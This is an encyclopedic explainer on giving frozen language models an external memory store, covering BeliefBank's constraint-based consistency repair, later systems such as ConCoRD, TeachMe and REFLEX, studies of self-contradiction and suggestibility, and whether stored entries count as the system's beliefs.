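# External memory on a frozen language model: accumulating beliefs without retraining

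## A fixed model with a store of its own outputs

An external memory for a language model is a body of text or data that sits outside the model and lasts from one use to the next. A surrounding program adds to it after the model has answered a question or finished a task, and copies parts of it into later queries. The model itself stays as it was. The combined system can still answer better in its hundredth session than in its first, because the hundredth query arrives with text that the first one lacked. Since 2021 researchers have used this arrangement to make a model's answers agree with one another, and more recently to let AI agents carry experience from one job to the next. (An agent here is a language model running in a loop in which it can act, for instance by editing files or querying a database.)

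### Why a frozen model starts from nothing

A language model's output depends on its weights, its context and some randomness in the choice of words. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training. The context is the text that the model receives for one query, including the question, any instructions and the conversation so far. The model can recite some facts from its weights alone, but anything else it needs has to be in the context, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains to Claude users.

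A frozen model is a trained model whose weights stay fixed while it is in use. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents run on frozen models because continual retraining is costly and complex. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) add that new training can erase old abilities and that every changed model must be evaluated and checked for safety again.

When the weights are fixed, a conversation does not change the model. A chat seems continuous only because the application resends the whole exchange at every turn. A new session starts with a fresh context, so nothing carries over from earlier sessions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that on Monday retries the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday.

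One remedy would be to keep the entire history in the context, but Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, give three reasons why this fails for long-running agents. First, histories that span many sessions outgrow any fixed limit. Most current Claude models accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Second, the computation needed to read a history grows with the square of its length. Third, models often miss facts in the middle of a long text.

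### The loop

The alternative is to keep the history outside and show the model a small part of it. The store is the saved text or data, outside the weights, that lasts from one query or session to the next. Each item in it is an entry, whether a sentence with a truth label, a rule or a whole file. The system then goes round four steps:

1. Retrieve. The program chooses entries that bear on the new query and puts them into the context.
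2. Answer. The frozen model reads the query and the entries, and responds or acts.
3. Write. The program saves something from what just happened, often in words that the model composes for the purpose.
4. Maintain. The program, or the model at its request, merges duplicates, settles conflicts and deletes what no longer helps.

In symbols, let q be the query, M the store, and B the budget, meaning the amount of context that the designer sets aside for entries. Then:

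C = R(q, M, B)

a ~ f_θ(q, C)

M′ = U(M, q, a, o)

R is the retrieval procedure and C is the text it selects. The model with weights θ is f_θ, and "~" means that the answer a is sampled according to the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. U covers both writing to the store and maintaining it. The letter o stands for whatever came back from outside, such as an error message or a user's correction, and M′ is the store used for the next query. Du and *ByteRover* (2026) write the loop in nearly the same form.

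θ carries no prime, because it is the same on every pass. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, make this the defining fact about such systems and compare the store to a diary, which helps its owner only when the owner consults it. It follows that whatever the system has gained since its release can reach the answer only through C. If R misses the right entry, the model responds as it would have on its first day.

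*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits U into two operations, extracting material worth keeping and fitting it into what the store already holds. The second is often neglected. Omri and colleagues report that maintenance is weak or absent in many current systems, so entries pile up. Not every step has to run on every query. Some systems retrieve once, at the start of a task, and others retrieve whenever the model requests it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. At that point R does not depend on q, and B alone determines what is selected.

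When R uses the query, it usually selects entries by text similarity. The older method counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, so a question about swallows finds entries containing "swallow". The newer method uses a separate neural network to turn each entry into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the query in the same way and takes the entries with the nearest lists. A question about car repair can then find a note about fixing an engine, even though the two share no words. However, the most similar entry isn't always the most useful. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" The model needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but another sentence in the store may well resemble the question more closely.

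The program can store raw records of tasks or more general entries drawn from them. An episode is the raw record of one task: what the user asked, what the model did and how it turned out. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, warn against confusing episodes with sessions, since one session can contain several attempts at tasks and one attempt can run over several sessions. A lesson is a rule, summary or strategy that a model infers from one or more episodes. Consolidation means rewriting episodes or older lessons into fewer, more general entries. In Du's example, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. Consolidation turns the three records into one entry stating that the user prefers day, month, year. This entry is shorter and easier to apply, but the amount of evidence behind it is lost unless the program also keeps the episodes.

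### Three queries

A question-answering model without a store can contradict itself within minutes. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) includes a real transcript in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless, that oxygen is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green.

Now suppose a program adds a store, empty at first, and can give the model at most one stored entry with each question. The first question is whether a swallow is a fish. Retrieval finds nothing, the model answers no, and the program saves the sentence "A swallow is not a fish." The second question is whether oxygen is colourless. The only entry is unrelated, so the program leaves it out. The model answers yes, and the program saves that too. The third question is whether a swallow has gills. The entry about swallows is the closer match, so the program gives the model that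 entry with the question, and the model answers no.

Kassner and colleagues tried that last step on a model called Macaw. When they asked about the gills with no context, Macaw answered yes. When they put the sentence about fish before the question, it answered no. That sentence was one of the model's own earlier answers, so in some sense the weights already held the information. Kassner and colleagues say they can only speculate about why a reminder helps; one of their guesses is that it directs the model's attention to the relevant facts. The order of the queries also matters, because if the question about gills had come first, the model would have answered yes and the store would have begun with an error.

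### What the store is often confused with

The most similar method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the context. RAG uses the same search methods, but it has only the first two lines of the notation above and lacks the third. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a read-only operation on a static collection. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) points out that RAG doesn't specify how an agent should form a memory from its own experience or revise it later. The distinction has become less clear since retrieval systems began to update their collections, and Hu and colleagues concede that both research communities now claim some of the same systems.

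Tablan and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of a store from that of document search. Their agents handled 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. Every agent could search the same collection of roughly 700 policy documents, which is ordinary RAG. Some agents also had a store, empty at the start, to which they added one rule after each attempt, in the form "when this situation arises, then do that". With the model Mistral Large, agents with a store that learned only whether an attempt had succeeded reached 1.6 times the success rate of agents with documents alone. Those that also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure reached 2.6 times that rate. So a store can add something that document search does not. The gain may be smaller on new tasks, because the later attempts repeated the same tasks and such rules help most when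 exactly the same situation returns. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a fact or pattern from the text in its context. For example, after seeing three dates in one format, it writes the fourth the same way. The effect ends with the session. A store keeps entries after the session ends, but it still relies on in-context learning because an entry has no effect until the model reads it in context. Chen and colleagues observe that context length is a property of the model, while long-term memory is a property of the system around it. A system can therefore have a very long context and no long-term memory.

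Summarising a conversation to save space, which Anthropic calls compaction, comes closer because the model writes the text that it later reads. When a conversation approaches the context limit, the application asks the model for a summary, replaces the full exchange with it, and continues the conversation. A new conversation the next day starts without the summary unless the program also saves it somewhere, in which case it has become an entry in the store. Repeated summarising also loses detail. Du imagines a week of work in which an early instruction never to call the production database directly remains after the first round of summarising but is gone by the third.

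Some neural networks contain memory modules. Memory Networks and Neural Turing Machines, both about a decade old, let a network read and write slots of numbers while it works through a problem. Kassner and colleagues class these as short-term working memory for a computation, unlike their own lasting collection of explicit sentences. Hu and colleagues also exclude techniques for managing the internal results a model caches as it reads its context.

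A store counts as this kind of memory if its entries come from the model's own outputs and outlast the session. Claude Code, for example, loads two kinds of file when a session opens, instruction files written by people and notes written by the model. Both reach the model as plain text in its context, but only the notes are memory in this sense. An entry counts as the model's own output if the model wrote it, even if the information in it came from elsewhere. When the banking agents saw the correct actions after a failure, the model wrote the rule, but someone else had supplied the answer.

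### From explicit beliefs to notes

Kassner and colleagues trace this idea to 1959, when John McCarthy envisioned programs that would hold their beliefs as formal propositions and reason about what follows from them. Research on belief maintenance in the 1980s added methods for tracking how beliefs depend on one another. A language model can now supply the propositions in ordinary English and in any quantity, though many are wrong.

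In 2021, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues proposed combining an unchanged model with a persistent memory of beliefs "layered on top". Their draft paper, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory*, described a system that took a fixed set of sentences and asked the model about them again. In the final paper, which replaced the draft, the BeliefBank system answered a stream of questions and built up its store as it went. It repaired conflicts among the answers and fed some answers back to the model as context.

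Agents began using the idea in 2023. Du's history of the field highlights Reflexion, which saved a written self-critique after each attempt at a task, and Generative Agents, a simulated town whose 25 characters stored observations and reflected on them. Developers can now use a ready-made version, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, in which a Claude model creates, edits and deletes files in a directory on the developer's side. The model has a standing instruction to look through that directory before doing anything else.

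A store that changes with use has problems that a fixed collection of documents largely avoids. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that moving knowledge out of the weights only relocates the conflict between keeping what works and taking in what is new. As the store grows, retrieval has to find the useful entry among more duplicates and near misses. An entry that was true when the model wrote it can remain in the store after the facts have changed. Errors also accumulate, because a wrong entry can distort later answers, which the program then saves.

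## BeliefBank: yes-or-no answers kept, checked and fed back

BeliefBank, a 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues, stores short sentences about animals and plants, each marked true or false. It uses a list of rules to find conflicts among them. It also gives the model its earlier answers as context, which they call "feedback".

### Beliefs, constraints and consistency

An entry consists of a sentence, a label (T for true or F for false) and a weight between 0 and 1. For example,

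("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9)

records that the model answered yes to the question whether a poodle is a dog, with a confidence of 0.9. Kassner and colleagues call such an entry a belief, in the thin sense that the system gives this answer when someone asks.

A constraint is a weighted rule linking the truth of two sentences:

("X is a dog" is T → "X has a tail" is T, 0.8)

If the store lists "a poodle is a dog" as true and "a poodle has a tail" as false, the system incurs a penalty of 0.8. A rule can also conclude that a statement is false. Expressing that nothing is both a bird and a fish takes two rules, one from bird to not-fish and one from fish to not-bird.

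A rule applies when the store contains its condition, and the store violates it when the conclusion has the wrong label. Consistency is then

consistency = 1 − (violated constraints ÷ applicable constraints)

Suppose the store lists a pine as a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. The rule that trees are plants applies, and the store satisfies it. The rules that plants are not vertebrates and that vertebrates are not plants also apply, and the store violates both. Consistency is therefore one third, because the store satisfies one of the three rules that apply.

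A high consistency score does not guarantee truth. If every sentence in the store were marked false, the rule about dogs and tails would never apply, so nothing could violate it. Kassner and colleagues therefore added weaker rules that run backwards, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", so that marking conditions false can no longer resolve every clash without penalty. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. Its answers would be consistent but useless.

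The score also depends on who chose the rules. In their draft paper, Kassner and colleagues point out that a model which calls a swallow both a bird and a fish contradicts itself only if it also holds that nothing can be both. They did not ask the model whether it accepted the rules, and left that to future work.

### Choosing the cheapest repair

There is usually more than one way to remove a clash, and the system picks the cheapest. It treats every answer as one more rule, whose penalty is the model's confidence, and looks for the set of labels that minimises

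cost = λ × (total weight of reversed answers) + (total weight of broken rules)

This problem is called weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability). The program rewrites each rule as an "or" statement, such as "a poodle has a tail, or a poodle is not a dog", then runs an existing solver called Z3. The factor λ sets how much weight the model's confidence gets relative to the rules. Kassner and colleagues tuned λ on facts kept out of the test.

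In one case from their experiments, the model answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. It had answered that a pine is a tree as well. The paper gives no weights for this case, so suppose that the confidences are 0.9 for "plant", 0.9 for "tree" and 0.6 for "vertebrate", that every rule weighs 1.0, and that λ is 1. Leaving aside the weaker backward rules, the main options are these:

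| Answers reversed | Cost of reversing | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "vertebrate" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "plant" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| "plant" and "tree" | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Changing nothing carries a penalty of 2.0 because calling the pine both a plant and a vertebrate breaks, in both directions, the rule that nothing can be both. Dropping "plant" alone breaks the rule that trees are plants. The remaining four combinations carry penalties between 1.5 and 2.9, so the solver drops "vertebrate".

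With these weights, the least confident answer was also the wrong one. If the model had instead given "vertebrate" a confidence of 0.95, and the store held only "plant" and "vertebrate", the solver would wrongly drop "plant", because 0.9 is less than 0.95. With "tree" in the store too, dropping "plant" carries a penalty of at least 1.8, so the solver correctly drops "vertebrate". A larger store can therefore give better answers without any change to the model, because one more correct entry can overturn an error even when the model was more confident in it than in the truth.

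None of this changes the model's context. When the system uses the solver alone, it answers a question with the label the store holds after the repair, so any improvement reaches the user without passing through the model.

### Choosing what to show the model

Feedback works through the model's context. Before asking about an animal or plant, the program gives the model three stored answers about it, a number Kassner and colleagues chose by trial. In the simpler version, on-topic feedback, the program draws the three at random.

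The other version, relevant feedback, uses the rules to find answers that bear on the question. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, the program works out which stored answers would clash with a yes and which with a no. A no would clash strongly with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates. The program takes the three strongest clashes from both sides. If it finds none, it uses a random answer about poodles.

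This differs from retrieval by text similarity. "A poodle is a bathroom" is about as similar to the question as "a poodle is a dog", but the program will skip it if no rule links bathrooms to animals. An obvious weakness of the method is that a stored answer that would clash with the new one may itself be wrong. The program can't tell which of the two is right, and it adds the stored one to the model's prompt.

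Kassner and colleagues suggest that feedback may also resolve ambiguities. For instance, "A swallow has wings" makes it clear that the next question is about the bird.

### The experiment

The rules came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. Kassner and colleagues picked 121 common concepts, such as "mammal", and left out ambiguous words such as "bat". They turned ConceptNet's statements about these concepts into rules and checked them by hand, which left 1,836. They also assumed, as an approximation, that neighbours in a classification (dogs and birds, say) never overlap. This gave 388 pairs of mutually exclusive concepts, with two rules for each pair, and brought the total to 2,612 rules.

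For the facts, the researchers chose 85 animals and plants. They labelled the most basic sentences about them by hand and used the rules to work out the other labels, which gave 12,525 labelled sentences. The model was Macaw, which had already been trained on about 400,000 questions and answers. It stayed frozen and answered yes or no for each sentence.

The researchers asked the questions in ten batches of about 1,250 and scored everything in the store after each batch. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of "true" labels that are right) and recall (the share of true sentences that are labeled "true"). Most of the sentences are false, so a system that said no to everything would have scored well on a plain percentage of correct answers.

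| Version | F1, batch 1 | F1, batch 10 | Consistency, batch 1 | Consistency, batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| On-topic feedback | 69.2 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| Constraints | 72.3 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and constraints | 72.4 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Macaw's F1 did not improve when it ran alone, while every version that used the store improved. The solver raised the final F1 by 16.5 points, and adding feedback raised it by less than one point more.

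The table also shows that consistency and accuracy are only loosely related. After the first batch, the solver had brought consistency to 98.2, but F1 was only about three points above the raw model. Over the next nine batches, consistency fell by two points, but F1 rose by more than 13 because the solver had more answers to weigh against each other. On-topic feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points over the raw model without making the answers more consistent.

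Macaw made the kind of errors that the rules could catch. Its recall was about 98% and its precision about 54%, so it answered yes to nearly all the true sentences but also to many false ones, including "a poodle is a bathroom". If a rule says that two things exclude each other and both are marked "true", the conflict can only be resolved by changing at least one to "false", which is the correction most of these errors needed.

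Kassner and colleagues derived much of the answer key from the same rules that the solver enforces, so labels that obey the rules are more likely to match the key. The solver's gain would probably be smaller if people had assigned the key's labels one by one.

In one of two further trials of feedback, the program gave Macaw random answers about other animals and plants. F1 ended at about 72 and consistency at about 74, not significantly different from the results without feedback. So extra text in the context had to be about the right subject to help.

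In the other trial, the researchers first collected Macaw's raw answers to all the questions, then asked every question again with relevant context chosen from the whole collection. F1 reached only 74.5, even though there were far more answers to choose from than in the batch-by-batch version. The context consisted of raw answers, including all of Macaw's original errors. In the batch-by-batch version, Macaw answered with feedback from the second batch onwards, and these better answers entered the store and served as context for later batches.

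Human corrections can start the same cycle of improvement. In a brief test, a person corrected all the wrong entries after the first batch, six on average, and the system then continued with the solver. Final F1 and consistency each rose two points beyond the gain from the corrected entries alone. The paper doesn't specify what the average is taken over, but it is presumably per animal or plant, since a first batch of 1,250 answers from Macaw must have contained far more than six errors. That would make about 500 corrections in all.

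### A rat that became a cat

The solver sometimes introduces errors while making the store more consistent. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this. The store also contained the answers that rats catch mice, have tails and have fur, and several weak rules linked these traits to being a cat. A strong rule that cats are felines supported the correct answer, because the store also contained the answer that a rat is not a feline. But that rule had a finite weight, and the weak rules together outweighed it.

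In an invented example, the model's confidence in "a rat is not a cat" is 0.9 and the rule about felines weighs 1.0, so calling the rat a cat carries a penalty of 1.9. Breaking seven weak rules weighted 0.3 each carries a penalty of 2.1, so the reversal has the lower penalty. Adding up penalties treats the seven rules as independent evidence, although having fur and having a tail both follow from being a mammal and do little to identify which mammal. A heavier rule about felines would fix this case, but Kassner and colleagues found that the system stayed sensitive to the number and weights of the rules even after automatic tuning.

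Feedback introduces its own kind of error, in which one false entry in the store leads to another, depending on the order of the questions. Macaw answered that a poodle is a dog when asked without context. But when its context included "a poodle is not a mammal", stored from an earlier wrong answer, it answered that a poodle is not a dog.

### Doing without hand-written rules

BeliefBank's main limitation is that people supplied its constraints. The constraints covered a small set of concepts and used the same wording as the facts, so the program could easily tell when one applied. Questions from ordinary users come without constraints and can be worded in any way.

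*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses a second neural network to estimate the rules. Its system, ConCoRD, passes pairs of answers to a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More confident predictions produce heavier constraints, and a MaxSAT solver then chooses among the answers as before. ConCoRD can also handle questions that don't have yes-or-no answers. In one example, the base model's top-ranked answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model detects a contradiction, and the solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to the base model's next-ranked answer, Kabul.

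Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank data with two sizes of Macaw. With the smaller model, it raised F1 from 83.1 to 91.4. Under the same conditions, the hand-written rules raised F1 to only 86.2, though they left the answers slightly more consistent (93.4 against 92.0). The starting F1 is much higher than the 69.3 reported in 2021, so the two papers' results are not comparable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ConCoRD achieved a higher F1 because it discards doubtful links, whereas the hand-written set applies every rule rigidly.

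If a sentence implies many others and the model gets a few of those wrong, the penalties add up against the sentence even when most of what it implies is true. ConCoRD therefore favours labellings in which a sentence and its consequence are both true, which consistently improved results. The estimated rules are not reliable everywhere. When the researchers kept only the implications and removed the contradictions, the smaller Macaw scored 82.7, slightly worse than with no repair. The best choice of inference model also varied between tasks. ConCoRD repairs one batch of answers at a time and has no lasting store.

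*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that also has an external memory but relies on a person to find the errors. TeachMe backs each answer with a short argument. Asked whether a magnet can attract a penny, it answers yes, on the grounds that magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user objects that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tries again with the premise that magnets attract copper, and the user marks that as false. TeachMe saves both corrections. When later asked about a copper pan, it retrieves the sentence about magnets and copper, and the model answers correctly. Most entries in the memory are the user's statements, whereas BeliefBank stored the model's own.

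For each question, TeachMe retrieves up to five sentences that share words with it and has the frozen model try to build an argument starting from each one. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied the key fact whenever the system got a practice question wrong. On 500 new science questions, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. The same model scored 75.2% when it answered directly, without an argument, so TeachMe's advantage was less than two points.

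They then asked eight colleagues to correct the system on five questions each. Its score on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. This was a small test on questions chosen because TeachMe did poorly on them. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. In one of the seven, the question was which animal breathes water with gills. TeachMe correctly chose salmon at first, but switched to penguins after retrieving a user's true but irrelevant statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

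Retrieval was TeachMe's weakest part. In 27 of 50 failures from the simulated test, the needed fact was in the store but was not retrieved. TeachMe also can't detect when two users, or one user on two occasions, have given it contradictory information. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues suggest a check like BeliefBank's to find these contradictions.

A third approach is to get the rules from the same model whose answers are being checked. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called REFLEX. In the paper's opening example, a model rates both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" as true, with more confidence in the second. REFLEX prompts the model to explain why each statement might be true. For giraffes, the model generates two premises, that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. REFLEX then prompts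 the model separately to judge whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion, because a model can generate an explanation that it would reject if asked directly.

The program repeats this for the premises themselves and adds the negation of every sentence, with a rule that exactly one of each pair should be true. The graph for a single question has over 350 nodes. A MaxSAT solver removes the clashes with the smallest total penalty, and the system reads its answer from what is left. In the example, the system drops the claim about spiders.

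On three sets of multiple-choice questions, consistency rose to about 96%, from between 85.7% and 88.2%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set, 74.0% to 75.0% on another and 80.2% to 80.0% on the last. The solver corrected some answers but made others wrong. For instance, the system concluded that a human can't survive the loss of a lung, because the model had never produced the rule that one lung is enough. Of the 50 wrong answers the researchers examined, about 30% involved missing rules, and about another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct.

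BeliefBank and ConCoRD became much more accurate as they became more consistent, but REFLEX did not. This may be because their rules added outside information, which came from ConceptNet and human checkers in BeliefBank and from a second network in ConCoRD. In REFLEX the answers and the rules come from the same weights, so the solver can only check the model's beliefs against each other. The tests differ too much for this comparison to confirm that explanation, and BeliefBank's solver had unusually easy errors to fix because Macaw tended to answer yes.

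REFLEX also drops BeliefBank's lasting store and builds a new graph for each question. Kassner and colleagues name a graph that persists across questions as future work. None of the three successors combines automatic rules with a store that grows from the model's own answers, and running BeliefBank on ordinary questions would require both.

### Contradictions in newer models

More capable models still contradict themselves. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Lin and colleagues asked 12 models to compare pairs of items, such as which of two came earlier, and measured the share of comparisons that would have to be reversed to put the items in a single order. The share was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1 on one set of 20 items and 14.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini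 on another. Several small models exceeded 50%. Some models had no contradictions on particular tasks, but none avoided them on every task. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Consistency also varies with the subject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each statement by how well a model's support for it holds up across the model's other beliefs. Over 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of treatments. Results on animals and plants may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will perform in medicine.

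The recent work closest to BeliefBank is Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan's *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026). They wrote 390 case files, each containing premises about something like a meeting schedule or access rights, with several connected questions. The model answers that a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them or remains unknown. It then translates its answer into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the premises and all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of conflicting statements, and the model gets up to two attempts at a repair. The program prioritizes repairs that leave earlier answers unchanged.

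Their main measure is stricter than BeliefBank's, because a set of answers counts as consistent only if it contains no contradictions. The solver raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets from 56% to 94%, and its accuracy on single questions from 80% to 85%. A common alternative is to sample 20 answers to each question and take a majority vote. This gave slightly better accuracy, 86%, but only 63% of the sets were consistent, because each vote covers only one question. It also took 2.75 times as long as the plain model, compared with 1.55 times for the solver.

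A system could score well on this measure by answering "unknown" to everything, just as BeliefBank could have by marking everything false. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%. They also found that letting the program revise earlier answers, rather than only the latest one, raised the share of consistent sets only slightly, from 89% to 91% averaged over five models.

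Checking is easier in this setting than in BeliefBank's because the solver can rely on the premises of a case file, which are given and correct, and the record of answers lasts only as long as the case. An agent with a long-term store has neither advantage. MOSAIC, the system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), at least checks for conflicts when it saves new information. It links its entries in a graph, compares each new piece of information with the existing entries, and raises a warning if it finds a conflict, which it may then resolve by updating or deleting an entry.

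## When a stored sentence counts as a belief

Kassner and colleagues describe BeliefBank's entries as the beliefs of the overall system, even where Macaw, the model inside it, would have answered differently. Nobody thinks that a library believes its books, so the description needs an argument. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A system believes a statement if its answers agree with that statement however someone words the question, and also agree with what follows from it.
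2. A model with a store gives answers that agree with the entries.
3. So the combined system believes its entries, including those that the model alone would contradict.

If the argument works, the system in the earlier swallow example believes that swallows lack gills, but Macaw alone does not.

### Belief as a pattern of answers

The argument starts from interpretationism, a philosophical view that defines belief by behaviour alone. On this view, something has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs that all depended on the same unknown.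 For example, a model might have to estimate the chance that a patient is ill, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse a bet at stated odds.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. No single number could predict a model's answers if they had little to do with each other. For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers put the rest in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The test involved no store, so it supports the definition but not the claim about stores. The test also makes belief a matter of degree, which seems right, since people don't draw every consequence of what they believe either.

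Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is uncomfortable using the word "belief" for a bare language model. In the strict sense, such a model is a function from text to probabilities for the next word, and it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Shanahan thinks "belief" belongs first to creatures that find things out and then act differently, like a person who checks whether a pot is full. The word fits better as a system gains ways to look and act. On this view, a model combined with external memory is a better candidate for belief than the model alone, at least if the combined system writes down what it finds and later acts on the note.

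The part of the definition about implications is the hardest to meet, because a system can repeat an entry perfectly and still miss what follows from it. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy and asks for a satay recipe three months later. If the user asks "What am I allergic to?", the program finds the entry and the model answers correctly. But the recipe request mentions neither peanuts nor allergies, so the program may retrieve nothing and the model may suggest peanut sauce. *Keep It InMind* (2026) presents a benchmark for such failures. It pairs each indirect request with a direct question, to distinguish facts that a system never stored from facts that it stored but didn't use. The paper attributes the failures to the program choosing entries before the model has seen the one that matters. By the definition above, a system that answers the direct question but fails the indirect request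 only partly believes that its user has an allergy.

The definition also allows false beliefs, since answers can agree with one another and still be wrong. People have false beliefs too, so this is not a fault in the definition, but it means that consistent answers are evidence of belief, not knowledge.

### Whether the answers follow the entries

When BeliefBank uses only its solver, its answers match the stored entries by construction, but when a model has to read the entries and respond, the match has to be measured.

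*Is this machine playing?* (2026) offers some of the clearest evidence that memory entries can control behaviour. In the study, agents spent 30 hours exploring a world of blocks and kept written memory files. One of their later goals was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The world began with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but an agent could make more by throwing a rock hard enough. After the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change.

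Other agents often fail to act on correct entries. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) used tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance that depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest tasks, the fact had since changed. When the program retrieved entries by similarity, the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 episodes. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, acted on that value in only 30 of them.

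That puts the rate of ignored entries at 45%, which is probably a little high. The scoring program looked for the exact value in the agent's commands. A person who checked 100 sampled cases disagreed with the program on seven, all of them real uses that the program had missed. The retrieved text also often contained the old value next to the new one, so some of these agents may have followed the old value rather than ignored the entries altogether. But conflicting entries can't be the whole explanation, because agents that received a full transcript of earlier sessions still failed to use all the facts they needed in up to half of the tasks that required several.

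Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether the content of an entry affects performance. They altered the text retrieved from four memory systems, for example by swapping in material from unrelated tasks or replacing it with strings of symbols. Performance usually dropped sharply when they altered raw episodes but hardly changed when they altered lessons. One of the systems, ReasoningBank, gives the model only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four kinds of web task, yet replacing them with meaningless symbols made almost no difference.

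This is a problem for the argument, because a store can improve an agent's results without the agent doing what the entries advise, so a gain in accuracy is not enough to show that a system believes its lessons. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons were too vague to guide the agent's actions, that models relied more on the immediate context than on retrieved text, and that some tasks needed only what the model had learned in training. The block-building result fits this explanation, since the trick with the rock was specific and the agent could not have made much progress without it.

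### Suggestibility and what the weights already hold

Models also differ in how readily they accept what they read. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with six models and seven tasks. Each model answered practice questions, saw the correct answers and wrote critiques of its own work. For a new question, the program retrieved the critiques from the five most similar practice questions and added a general summary. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points compared with the same models without memory, but some models gained far more than others.

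To explain the differences, Hassell and colleagues measured what they call suggestibility:

suggestibility = accuracy with truthful critiques − accuracy with misleading critiques

In this measurement, the critiques were about the same question the model had to answer, and the misleading ones treated a wrong answer as correct. A model that ignored critiques would score zero, and one that always followed them would score 100 points.

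Across the 42 combinations of model and task, more suggestible models tended to gain more from stored critiques. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was a moderate 0.402 (p = 0.008). The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the 42 points come from only six models. When the gain was measured against models that had retrieved examples and their correct answers but no critiques, the correlation fell to 0.077 (p = 0.626). Suggestibility may therefore reflect how well a model uses outside information in general, but it doesn't explain what critiques add to plain examples.

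The same readiness makes a model easy to mislead. On a ranking task, GPT-5 answered 81.6% of the questions correctly without help, 100% with truthful critiques and 26% with misleading ones. Llama 4 Scout, the least suggestible model, fell only from 38.8% to 36% with misleading critiques, but it rose only to 64% with truthful ones, even though they stated the correct answer. A model that reliably follows its entries comes closest to satisfying the argument, but the system around it will then also believe any errors in the store.

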